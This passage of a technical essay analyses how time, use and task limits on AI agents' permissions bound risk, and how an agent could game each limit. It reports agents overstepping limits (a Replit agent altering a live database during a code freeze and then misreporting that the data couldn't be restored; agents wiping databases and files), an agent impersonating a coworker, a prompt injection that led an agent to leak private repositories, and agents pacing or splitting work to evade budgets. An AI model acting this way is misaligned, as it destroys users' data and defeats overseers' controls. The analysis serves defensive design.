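4. The system matches the messages that services sent one another with those that they received, to find any still on their way.
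5. It concludes that the root is quiescent, that it isn't, or that the evidence is insufficient. Waiting longer never turns the third answer into the first.

Stopping everything the task has touched would go too far, because the email service may have a worker that also sends invoices for another department. The invoicing can continue if it has a valid authorization of its own, but the system has to switch it to that authorization explicitly, so that it doesn't keep running under the merge's old permission.

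A test with simulated services shows why the second step is necessary. The controller tried to stop a job that was already scheduled. The job still took effect in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where it only closed the epoch at the issuer. In both cases where the service also had a fence, the service rejected the job. The fence also worked in one case where the system had restarted and in another where a second process was using old data. All 17 cases in the full test ended as expected. They ran on one local system, so they check the design's logic and not whether real email, payment or cloud services would work with it.

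The main practical obstacle is that every service the agent can reach has to recognise epochs, install fences and report what it has accepted. If the email service does none of this, the company can't establish that the overnight messages have stopped. The company could still have given the email request its own expiry time, such as midnight, at the start, provided that the email service enforces it.

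## Which measure follows the risk

A permission becomes riskier the longer it stays valid, even if the agent never uses it, because a thief has more time to find the token. Each call the agent makes also adds risk, because it may be a mistake. The table sorts the main risks by what makes them grow, with the agent that merges customer records as the example.

| What the risk grows with | What could go wrong | Limit that measures it |
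|---|---|---|
| Time held | Someone steals the token, the facts behind the approval change, or everyone forgets that the permission exists | Time limit |
| Uses | The agent merges two different people, or hostile text leads it to make a harmful edit | Use limit |
| Changes of task | The merge ends but the permission still works | Task limit |
| Severity of one call | The agent deletes the whole customer table | None of the three |

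### A model with two terms

Suppose that a permission causes λ incidents on average for every hour it is valid, used or not, and that each call has a probability *p* of causing one. Over *H* hours and *N* calls,

expected incidents = λ*H* + *pN*.

For illustration, let λ be 0.001, or one incident per 1,000 hours (about six weeks) that a permission is valid, and let *p* be 0.0001, or one incident per 10,000 calls.

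| | Busy agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20,000 | 400 |
| Hours held | 8 | 720 |
| Time term, λ*H* | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| Use term, *pN* | 2 | 0.04 |

The busy agent causes about two incidents per working day on average, and almost none of that risk comes from how long it holds the permission. If it made the same 20,000 calls in four hours instead of eight, the expected number of incidents would fall only from 2.008 to 2.004. For the slow agent, which makes about one call every two hours for a month, 95% of the risk comes from how long it holds the permission.

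A limit only removes exposure that the work doesn't need. If the busy agent's task takes 20,000 calls, a use limit of 20,000 prevents only the calls beyond that number, so the two expected incidents remain. If the slow agent finishes its work after 200 hours, the remaining 520 hours contribute 0.52 of the 0.72 incidents in its time term without any benefit. A task limit, which ends the permission when the work is done, would remove those 0.52 incidents.

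### One limit in different units

If an agent works at a constant pace of *v* calls an hour, then *N* = *vH*, and the model becomes

expected incidents = (λ + *pv*) × *H* = (λ/*v* + *p*) × *N*.

The busy agent makes a steady 2,500 calls an hour, so an eight-hour limit and a 20,000-call limit end its permission at the same moment and allow the same risk. The choice between time and calls matters only when the pace varies or the issuer doesn't know it.

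The two terms are equal at a pace of λ/*p*, which is ten calls an hour with these values. Above that pace most of the risk comes from use, and below it most comes from time. The agent with the customer records goes above and below that pace in a single day. An hour of continuous editing, at 7,200 edits, adds 0.72 to the use term and 0.001 to the time term. If the agent then waits 15 hours for an employee's answer, only the time term grows, by 0.015.

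The risk from token theft depends on both time and use. A time limit lowers the chance that a thief finds a token while it still works, and the number of uses left determines how much the thief can then do.

### What is known about the hourly rate

Evidence on the time term mostly concerns how much granted permission goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permission than they needed.

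One worked example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

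These findings indicate how much a thief or a hijacked agent could do with a forgotten permission. They don't measure how often thefts happen, so λ, the number of thefts per hour, remains a guess. It probably isn't constant, since some thieves try a leaked token within minutes and others find it months later.

This uncertainty hardly matters for the busy agent, because the hourly incident rate would have to be 250 times higher, or one incident every four hours, before elapsed time added as much risk as use.

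### What is known about the rate per call

The evidence on use is better because researchers can record every step an agent takes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Each step in their data is one thought, one action and its result, so it roughly corresponds to a tool call.

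A safety audit of these runs found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a weeks-long experiment.

Rahman and colleagues don't convert this into a rate, but the average lengths of their runs imply about 78,000 steps in total. That is one unsafe action per 1,200 steps, about eight times the illustrative value of *p*. At that rate, the busy agent would cause about 17 incidents in its 20,000 calls. The slow agent's use term would rise from 0.04 to 0.33. If λ were also half the assumed value, the slow agent's two terms would be nearly equal. The estimate is rough because the agents worked in test environments, and the two AI judges that assessed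 the runs disagreed more about unsafe actions than about other failures.

### Whether errors come at a steady rate

The term *pN* assigns every call the same risk. If calls also succeed or fail independently, even a small error rate makes a long run without errors unlikely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the standard baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

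Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in data from METR, which measures which tasks agents can complete and how long those tasks take people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the agent would complete a two-hour task about 25% of the time. The model also predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15.

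Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, which can fail independently and which the agent must all get right. But task length is measured by the time a person would need, which doesn't correspond to the agent's clock time or its number of calls. An agent may do an hour of human work in two minutes and 30 calls. METR's data also record whether the agent completed the task, and most failures to do so cause no damage.

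In February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* uses a more flexible curve, with a parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate stays constant and is below 1 if the rate declines during a task. Ord reports values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. If agents really became safer as they went on, a limit that cuts off the later calls would remove the least dangerous ones.

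*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't establish a decline in the failure rate within a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in each hour of an easy task and 50% of the time in each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, 30% of all runs fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the failure rate among them drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, even though the rate within each task is constant.

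Zhao tested what happens within a task by counting steps. The model Qwen3-8B had to carry a number through a chain of small sums, each using the previous result. Zhao gave it 100 chains, eight times each, at a length of 24 steps and again at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With a second model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31.5 percentage points.

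Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short chain. The experiment used sums instead of tools, but it suggests that the chance of an error depends on the size of the job as well as on the step. The fresh start helped because it gave the model a short prompt and a correct intermediate result, which replacing an expired permission does not do.

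### Errors that lead to more errors

Rahman and colleagues tested independence directly on agents at work, using labels that people had checked for every step.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Errors are clearly not independent from step to step. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, these figures would make about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run in software engineering and 11.2% in computer use. An issuer who measured the error rate only while runs were going well would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of 1.6 in software engineering and 2.1 in computer use. The share of mistakes that are new also falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, because more of the later ones follow from earlier errors.

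Part of this clustering may come from hard tasks, which produce strings of wrong steps even if no step causes the next. Wang and colleagues raise this problem, but they also cite tests that hold the model and the task fixed. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave the usual path if the previous call had done so.

One likely cause is the record of past mistakes in an agent's context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which counts turns, found that models did better over long tasks when they could see only their most recent turns. Asking them to check their own work did not fully remove the effect of past mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the same experiments, the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning first may help with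 errors that a model copies from its own history, but it can't repair a file that an earlier call damaged.

Agents can also drift away from their goal. *Technical Report* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. All drifted to some extent when circumstances changed or something pushed them towards another goal, and they became more prone to copying earlier patterns as the context filled up. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent models mostly kept to their goal in a stock-trading simulation, but when they took over the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued in the same direction. A count of calls tracks this risk loosely, since one call may return three words and another a 50-page document.

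The expected number of incidents is the same whether or not incidents are independent, as long as *p* is the average probability over all calls. Dependence changes how the incidents are spread. If the busy agent's two expected incidents were independent, it would have an 86% chance of causing at least one. If incidents came in bunches of ten, the average would still be two, but the chance of any incident would fall to 18%, and there would be at least ten whenever any occurred.

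Clustering also means that an agent's tenth call, just after a mistake, can be much more dangerous than its 400th call after a clean run. Few errors are visible when they happen, which makes it hard to suspend a permission as soon as the agent makes one, even though doing so would make sense. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents noticed their first mistake without an error message only about one time in seven, and the best of six AI judges could locate it in fewer than a third of long runs. A use limit applies whether or not anyone notices an error.

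### When one call does the damage

A count of calls is least useful when one call can do more harm than all the others together. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. By the ninth day of an 11-day project for SaaStr, the user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. That day, the agent nevertheless ran a command to change the structure of the live database, which erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored.

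The damage took one command and a few seconds. A 60-minute limit would not have stopped it if the permission had been granted recently, and a 500-use limit would have stopped it only if the agent had already used up its allowance. A task limit might have prevented it. If the agent's permission to change the live database had ended when the freeze began, the server would have refused the command. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the credential still worked.

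Other agents have been just as quick. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Even Deochake's heartbeats, which cut an agent off within 40 seconds of a shutdown, would have been too slow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 460 a second in September 2026. Restoring the data doesn't always work either. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

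Most calls change nothing that matters. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message affected anything outside the agent.

To include severity, the model has to multiply the probability of each mistake by the loss it would cause. If each of 400 edits has a 0.0001 chance of a mistake that costs $10 to correct, the expected loss is 40 cents. One further call with the same chance of wrongly deleting the customer table, at a cost of $1 million, adds $100 to the expected loss, or 250 times as much as all the edits together.

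The possible loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, in their use of the term, leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, such as setting a flag that the agent can clear again.
- **Compensable** actions allow a partial remedy, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email.
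- **Irreversible** actions have no affordable remedy, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

These classes depend on the tools, not the model. A better model may choose its actions more carefully, but it can't take back a payment that has settled.

### Risk tokens and insurance

An issuer can limit an agent's total risk instead of its number of calls, by deducting each action's risk from an allowance. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed this in 2004 for access to secret documents. Its report, as quoted by Parkinson and colleagues, defines one token as the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's access to one document, on screen only. Riskier access would use more tokens. Employees would receive a new allowance each year and would have to ask a manager if they needed more.

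The definition includes a length of time and a number of documents, so one token can measure either kind of exposure. It also includes the form of access, because a paper copy is easier to carry away. Later designs let employees buy tokens from one another or charged them for using powerful roles. Their designers found two difficulties. Someone had to set a price for every task, and people might spend whatever they had left just before the allowance expired.

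*Insuring Every Action* gives each risky type of agent action a safe default, which is a weaker step that records what the agent wanted to do. For an edit, the default is to compute the changes without applying them. For a deletion, it is to log the request, and for a large payment, to prepare a draft for a person to approve. The toll charged for the real action covers the extra loss it might cause compared with its default. The system carries out the action only if the toll fits within the remaining reserve, and otherwise takes a safer step.

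If the SaaStr agent had worked under such a system with a small reserve, its command would have produced a log entry. However, across four test settings, the reserve needed to allow half of the agents' risky actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so no single figure would suit both a database and a refund desk.

### The Irreversibility Budget

Separate limits on each agent can still allow a large combined loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a day. If a supplier announces a price rise, all 50 agents may decide to buy at once, and every order will be within the agent's limit.

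In Mohammadi's design, the agents draw on one shared account.

1. Before an agent places an order, a trusted pricing service estimates how much the company would lose if it had to back out. The agent has no say in the price.
2. The service uses a pessimistic figure, which the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the example, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the service charges 52% of the value. A $15,000 order therefore costs $7,800.
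3. The system reserves that amount if the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company can all cover it.
4. If any of them can't, the system refuses the order or refers it to a person, who can approve a separate, recorded exception.

At that rate, 32 orders of $15,000 use up the $250,000. The average actual loss on them is 25% of their $480,000 total value, or $120,000, about half of what the company can tolerate.

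Mohammadi compared this account with individual limits in 300 simulated runs, without using any AI models. With individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents the factor was 48. With the shared account, losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance regardless of the number of agents, and never exceeded it. This result follows largely from the design, since only the shared account added up the orders. The tests of split transactions are more informative, because splitting would also defeat a limit on the size of each call. When colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, individual limits let all of it through, while the shared account allowed $459,000 however finely they split it.

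The account can also block useful work. It allowed every routine order before the price rise but only 14% of the orders after it. Once the agents had spent the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next period.

### Losses that depend on one another

The guarantee depends on charging each action accurately for its risk. When Mohammadi halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, losses exceeded it in 77%. A system can reduce the effect of such misreporting by inferring each action's type from the tool and the request, and by applying the highest matching charge when the type is unclear.

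The right charge is harder to set for actions whose losses depend on one another. The account adds up charges calculated as if each order goes wrong separately. In one test, the event that made all the agents buy also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every order went to a supplier that then refused refunds. Each order lost 75% of its value on average, but the account had charged only 52%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the account still showed the company within its budget.

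Raising the price when such an event begins works only if the system detects the event almost immediately. With a delay of five ticks in a rush of 50, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten ticks was no better than never detecting the event. Mohammadi leaves open how to price dependent actions.

The problem is likely to be common, because agents that read the same text tend to act alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action in response.

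Even the single agent with the customer records can have this problem. If the company has a backup, each wrong merge is easy to reverse, and 400 small charges may seem enough to cover the risk of 400 edits. But if the backup turns out to be damaged, all the wrong merges become permanent at once. The sum of separate charges leaves out this risk, so the company would also have to set aside something for the failure of the backup itself.

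## What an agent that chooses its own pace can do to each limit

So far, the agent that edits customer records has made 120 edits a minute when busy and paused when it had to wait. But an agent decides when to make its calls, so it can also speed up, hold back or divide its work differently. A limit that looks strict at the agent's usual pace may allow much more at another, and an agent with bad aims would choose whichever pace suited them. The company therefore needs to know how much each limit allows in the worst case.

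### Ordinary scheduling, deliberate pacing and theft

An agent's edits may, for innocent reasons, cluster just before its permission expires. In the benchmark runs that Mohammadi analysed, only 22% of tool calls affected anything outside the agent, and those calls typically came near the end of a run. An agent that merges records has to search before it can edit, so its edits would also come late, even if it had no information about the limit.

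An agent paces itself deliberately when it times its calls to get more out of the limit. It might do this because of hostile text it has read, or because its training gave it aims that the company doesn't share. Wei and Xiong grade attackers by what they control, from someone who can only place text where the agent will read it to someone who has altered the model itself. They advise treating the model as a "talented, corruptible employee" in every case.

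A thief who copies a token also chooses how fast to use it, but has to steal another when it expires, whereas the agent receives a new one.

The bounds below apply to all of these cases, because a count of calls doesn't depend on why the calls were made. Arguments about incentives apply only to an agent or a thief that plans ahead.

### A time limit depends on top speed

Under a time limit *T*, an agent can make at most *v* × *T* calls, where *v* is now the highest pace the server will accept. The agent's past pace doesn't limit this number. Suppose the company watches the agent for a week, sees two edits a minute and concludes that an hour's permission allows 120 edits. An agent that had been holding back could make 7,200 in the next hour. If it sent its calls in parallel to a server that can process 50 a second, it could make 180,000.

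Without a rate limit on the server, a time limit doesn't give the company a reliable cap on how much the agent does. But it limits how long the agent can wait to act. An agent with a one-hour permission can't save it for the weekend, when nobody is watching, unless someone or something renews it.

### A use limit leaves the choice of calls open

Parakhin's theorem shows that a use limit of 500 allows 500 edits at any pace, but the agent chooses which 500 to make and when. Parakhin describes an agent that picks the most damaging operations as an open problem. The simulations didn't test this case because their agents acted at fixed rates or at random.

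The agent's choice of actions can greatly affect the loss. Suppose it could make 10,000 different wrong edits, of which 100 would cost the company $1,000 each and the rest $1 each. If it made 500 of them at random, about five would be expensive, and the expected loss would be $5,495. If its 500 edits included all 100 expensive ones, the loss would be $100,400, about 18 times as much. Making severe actions count more toward the limit narrows this gap.

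The agent can also choose when to misbehave. A use limit has no end date, so the agent can wait until the night before the company sends out its invoices, when wrong addresses would do the most harm. Or it can wait until just after a renewal. In Parakhin's banking simulation, a typical agent had about ten of its 60 operations left when the revocation came. An agent that planned ahead would start to misbehave with all 60 available. Simulation averages are therefore a poor guide to what such an agent could do, and the issuer should plan for the full *n*.

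### A budget for each task doesn't limit the sum

An agent can abuse a task limit by never finishing, which is why PORTICO doesn't wait for the agent to report that it has finished. An agent can also split one job into many small tasks. If each merge task allows 500 edits, an agent that opens ten tasks can make 5,000.

Wei and Xiong state this as a corollary to their theorem about budgets. An attacker who splits a goal into *m* tasks, each with a fresh budget *B*, can use *mB* in total. They propose a second budget, *B*ₚ, for the principal, meaning the user or organisation on whose behalf the tasks run. The service that grants permissions may only issue them against this budget. The proof is short:

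1. The service keeps one account of uses that tasks have reserved and uses that they have completed. Both start at zero.
2. Before a call, the service checks the account and reserves a use in a single step. It refuses if the two amounts together would exceed *B*ₚ.
3. When the call succeeds, the service moves that use from "reserved" to "completed", so the sum stays the same.
4. No step can take the sum above *B*ₚ, however many tasks or agents there are and however they time their calls.

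With a principal's budget of 2,000 edits, ten tasks of 500 could start, but together they would have to stop at 2,000.

The result depends on several assumptions. Every server must consult the account and refuse calls when it can't reach the account. Retries must carry keys so that the service counts each call only once, and a call with an unknown result must count as completed until someone establishes what happened. Services must report accurately and not carry out a call after accepting its revocation. The account must also cover everything that belongs to the principal, because an agent that can work through two accounts has two budgets.

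The corollary also covers only concurrent tasks, and Wei and Xiong call the budget "rolling". If completed edits stop counting against the budget when their task ends, an agent can run one 500-edit task after another and never have more than 500 edits counted. The principal's budget limits the lifetime total only if completed edits count permanently.

Controlling who can open a task is a partial remedy. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a new session starts only when an owner begins a task, so an agent can't get one by asking. That helps less if the owner approves requests by reflex.

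One agent can also spend a shared budget quickly and leave nothing for the others. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue workflow cut the work an innocent one could complete to 48%. Capping each workflow at 60% of the shared budget raised that figure to 89%.

### Limits that reset

Many limits on use, such as "500 edits a day", reset after a set period. If the count resets at midnight, an agent working at 120 edits a minute can make 500 edits just before midnight and 500 just after. It stays within each day's limit but makes 1,000 edits in 8 minutes and 20 seconds, twice as many as the rule seems to allow in a day.

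In general, a period of length *t* can overlap with at most ⌈*t*/*W*⌉ + 1 windows of length *W*, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The agent can use the full allowance in each, so

uses in any period *t* ≤ *n* × (⌈*t*/*W*⌉ + 1).

A sliding window prevents the doubling. The server stores the time of every edit and refuses a new one if the agent has made 500 in the previous 24 hours. This method needs more storage than a single counter, but it has no reset for the agent to exploit.

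Another solution is a refilling budget, a use limit that the issuer tops up at a fixed rate, to a maximum. Let the maximum be *C* and the rate *r*. At the start of any period the balance is at most *C*. Over a time *t*, the issuer adds at most *rt*. Each use takes one away and the balance can't fall below zero, so the agent can't use more than it started with plus what the issuer added:

uses in any period *t* ≤ *C* + *rt*.

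The agent reaches this maximum by spending the full balance at once and then each new use as it arrives. It loses any top-ups due while the budget is full. Parkinson and colleagues prove a similar bound for a budget that shrinks as the agent holds permissions rather than as it uses them. Their total also includes any extra credit the owner approves.

The table gives the most edits an agent can make under four limits that all sound like "500".

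| Limit | Any 10 minutes | Any 24 hours | Any 30 days | Any 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 a day, reset at midnight | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15,500 | 183,000 |
| 500 in any 24 hours (sliding) | 500 | 500 | 15,000 | 182,500 |
| Refilling: maximum 500, plus 500 a day | 503 | 1,000 | 15,500 | 183,000 |
| 500, never reset | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The refilling budget prevents the burst at midnight almost as well as the sliding window does. Over a year, however, the three limits that restore an agent's uses allow nearly the same total. Any of them will slow an agent that tries to alter 100,000 records, but it can still finish in about 200 days.

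Changing the length of the window only changes which problem remains. Mohammadi writes that "short windows bound bursts, longer windows bound campaigns", where a campaign is an attack spread over several windows. Budgets that reset with each window let through 72% of a simulated campaign paced over three windows. Mohammadi calls the alternative, a single account for the whole period with one and a half times the usual allowance, "an outage or a no-op" because it either blocked work or had no effect.

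Only a cap that never resets limits an agent's total use. If a rule restores even one use in each period, an agent that takes every use will eventually exceed any total the issuer names. Automatically granting another 500 edits whenever an agent has used 500 also leaves the total unlimited. But a permanent cap will also stop legitimate ongoing work, such as nightly cleaning of the records, until someone raises it.

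### When the agent knows which call is its last

The threat of losing a permission may keep an agent from misusing it, but that threat weakens as the permission runs out. Suppose each remaining edit is worth one point to the agent, a forbidden edit is worth ten, and the company would catch the forbidden edit and revoke the permission half the time. With 100 edits left, the agent risks an expected loss of 50 points to gain ten. With fewer than 20 left, the gain exceeds the expected loss, and on the last edit the agent has no remaining edits to lose.

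The same applies to the last minutes of a time limit or the last step of a task, if the agent knows that it won't get another. A refilling budget has no last use, so the threat stays in place, but total use is unlimited. Renewal that depends on good conduct also gives the agent a reason to behave until the end.

This argument assumes that the agent values future access. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that budgets can motivate agents this way, since an agent doesn't fear an audit as an employee might, and they conclude that the issuer has to enforce the budget. That seems right for a hijacked agent, which may care only about the attacker's instruction. If so, knowing when its access will end gives it no extra reason to misbehave, but the threat of revocation doesn't deter it either.

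### Use it or lose it

Expiry can also encourage waste, though the best evidence for this comes from people. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied 14.6 million purchases by US federal agencies between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Most agencies must commit their money by the end of the financial year or return it. The agencies made 8.7% of the year's spending in the last week, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

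The late spending also tended to go to lower-quality projects. Liebman and Mahoney compared the official quality ratings of 686 large computing projects, worth $130 billion in total. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating.

Their explanation, which doesn't require bad faith, is that an agency holds some money back because it doesn't know what it will need later. If the need never comes, the agency spends the money before it expires, on projects it would have rejected in March. It may also fear that Congress will cut its next budget if it leaves money unspent.

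The Justice Department could carry unspent computing money into the next year, and its computing purchases showed neither the surge nor the fall in quality. Liebman and Mahoney caution that the finding on quality comes from one department and few contracts. In their model, letting agencies carry money over produced a gain worth up to 13% of the budget, and a three-month grace period achieved almost three-quarters of that gain. According to a summary from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, carrying money over also gives Congress less control and may let officials put off decisions.

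Budget-aware role-based access control charged employees for using powerful roles, and its designers had the same worry about budgets that expired at the end of each round. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the designers hoped employees would save their budget because fast spenders were more likely to be audited. Parkinson and colleagues expect agents to do less tactical spending than employees, and they propose a budget that refills continuously instead of expiring at the end of a round.

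An agent merging records has no obvious reason to use its last 100 edits just because they are about to expire. It might have one if the issuer based tomorrow's limit on today's use, as Congress may do with budgets, and if training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks without running out of edits. It could then make needless edits to keep tomorrow's limit from being cut. An issuer can avoid that incentive by basing limits on the work the task requires.

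Carrying over unused edits would remove the incentive too, but it would permit larger bursts. With 500 edits a day and no maximum, an agent that did nothing for nine days could make 5,000 edits on the tenth. A refilling budget limits these bursts by discarding whatever exceeds its maximum, so an agent with a full budget still has a small incentive to use edits it would otherwise lose.

### Hiding the end from the agent

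If known end points cause trouble, the issuer could choose them at random. For example, the permission could have a one-in-500 chance of ending after each edit. It would then allow 500 edits on average, and while it lasted the agent could always expect about 500 more, so the agent would never make an edit knowing it was the last.

However, more than half of an honest agent's merges would stop early, because the permission would end before the 400th edit 55% of the time. The issuer could instead guarantee 400 edits and then apply a one-in-100 chance of ending the permission after each further edit. The average would still be 500 edits, and the merge could finish, but about 0.24% of such permissions would allow more than 1,000 edits. A hard maximum would prevent this, though an agent that got close to it would again know that its permission would soon end.

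### FlipIt and random expiry against thieves

The theory of random expiry times comes mainly from work on theft. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a resource such as a secret key. Either can take control at any time, the defender by changing the key and the attacker by stealing the current one, but each move carries a penalty. Neither player learns of the other's moves until making a move of their own. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty for moving.

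If the attacker learns nothing during the game, the defender should change the key at fixed intervals from a random starting time. This beats random intervals of the same average length, provided that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. If an interval has length *X*, a theft at a random moment lasts on average

E[*X*²] / (2 × E[*X*]),

where E means the average. Random intervals raise this figure because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. With an average of 60 minutes between changes, the results are as follows.

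| Time between changes | Average time a thief keeps the key |
|---|---|
| Always 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes, then a random wait averaging 30 | 37.5 minutes |
| Fully random (exponential), averaging 60 | 60 minutes |

If each theft also reveals when the defender last changed the key, an attacker facing a fixed schedule can work out every future change, steal the key immediately after each one and keep control almost all the time. With exponential intervals, the time since the last change doesn't help predict the next one, so the information is useless. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is then to steal at regular intervals or not at all. In their simulations, the mixed schedule in the table's second row, with well-chosen settings, improved the defender's score by 15% to 140% over fully random changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game*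 (2020) describes the same trade-off in terms of variance, which must be high to make the timing unpredictable but low to space the changes efficiently.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to passwords in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. They assume that a reset costs $17 and that control of the account is worth $2 a day. If the company resets passwords every 90 days, an attacker who learns the schedule controls the account almost all the time. The price of an attack matters at least as much as the timing of resets. If a stolen password costs the attacker $20, random resets every ten days on average make the attack unprofitable. If it costs $4, the best random schedule averages 289 days between resets, and the attacker still gains about $1.77 a day.

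### Does FlipIt fit an agent's token?

A thief learns that a stolen access token has expired when the server refuses the next call, and so knows when to steal another. Hiding the expiry schedule therefore achieves little. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models attackers who can detect a key's expiry with almost no effort. It finds that fixed intervals are the defender's best response when the attacker's timing follows independent random draws.

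Randomizing a token's lifetime can make little difference to how long a stolen token keeps working. Microsoft's access tokens have random lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes. If every lifetime in that range is equally likely, a token stolen at a random moment works for another 38 minutes on average, compared with 37.5 minutes if every token lasted 75 minutes.

FlipIt's advice about frequency is more useful. If a theft costs the attacker as much as ten minutes of access is worth, a defender who changes the token every nine minutes makes the theft unprofitable, even on a predictable schedule. Software can replace tokens easily, so this is more practical for agents than for people with passwords. But the advice assumes that access is worth the same in every minute, and a thief who can copy the whole customer table in 30 seconds doesn't need the rest of the nine minutes.

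The game fits the agent itself much less well than it fits a thief. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adapts FlipIt to insiders, lists the basic rules: play never ends, each player controls all of the resource or none of it, and neither knows who holds it without making a move. An agent with a valid permission doesn't need to take anything by stealth. The issuer knows the agent has the permission, and the agent gives up nothing to get a new one at each renewal. The game also scores players by their time in control, but the harm a fast agent does depends on the number of calls it makes. Even for thieves, *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) objects that the defender needs detailed knowledge of the attacker to choose a schedule.

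FlipIt shows that the defender gains from any information about the other side's moves, and this lesson does carry over to use limits. Unlike a time limit, a use limit can give warning of those moves. If the agent's client has recorded 400 edits but the server has counted 450, something else may be using the permission.

### Do agents react to the limits they can see?

An agent can plan around a limit only if it has information about it. The client can hide the token and its expiry time from the model, but the model can still count the calls in its context and may get other details of the limit from an error message. Showing the limit also helps with honest work, since an agent told that it has 50 edits left can finish the pairs it has started instead of beginning new ones.

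There is some evidence that agents respond to budgets. Parkinson and colleagues cite work by Tengxiao Liu and colleagues on agents that adjust their tool use to the budget they have left. That work is about getting more done with a limited number of calls, not about exploiting a permission. Parkinson and colleagues also cite tests of restraint by Kaiyue Yang and colleagues, in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

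The main question Parkinson and colleagues leave open is whether agents would hold fewer permissions if they could see the cost. They propose comparing four conditions: no information, an instruction to prefer weaker permissions, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of knowing about a limit from that of being unable to exceed it.

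A similar test could distinguish deliberate pacing from ordinary scheduling. The company could give an agent the same merge several times and change only the expiry it sees, from 500 edits to 600 or from one hour to two. If risky edits always come at the same stage of the merge, the task probably determines their timing. If they move with the visible limit, the agent is taking the limit into account.

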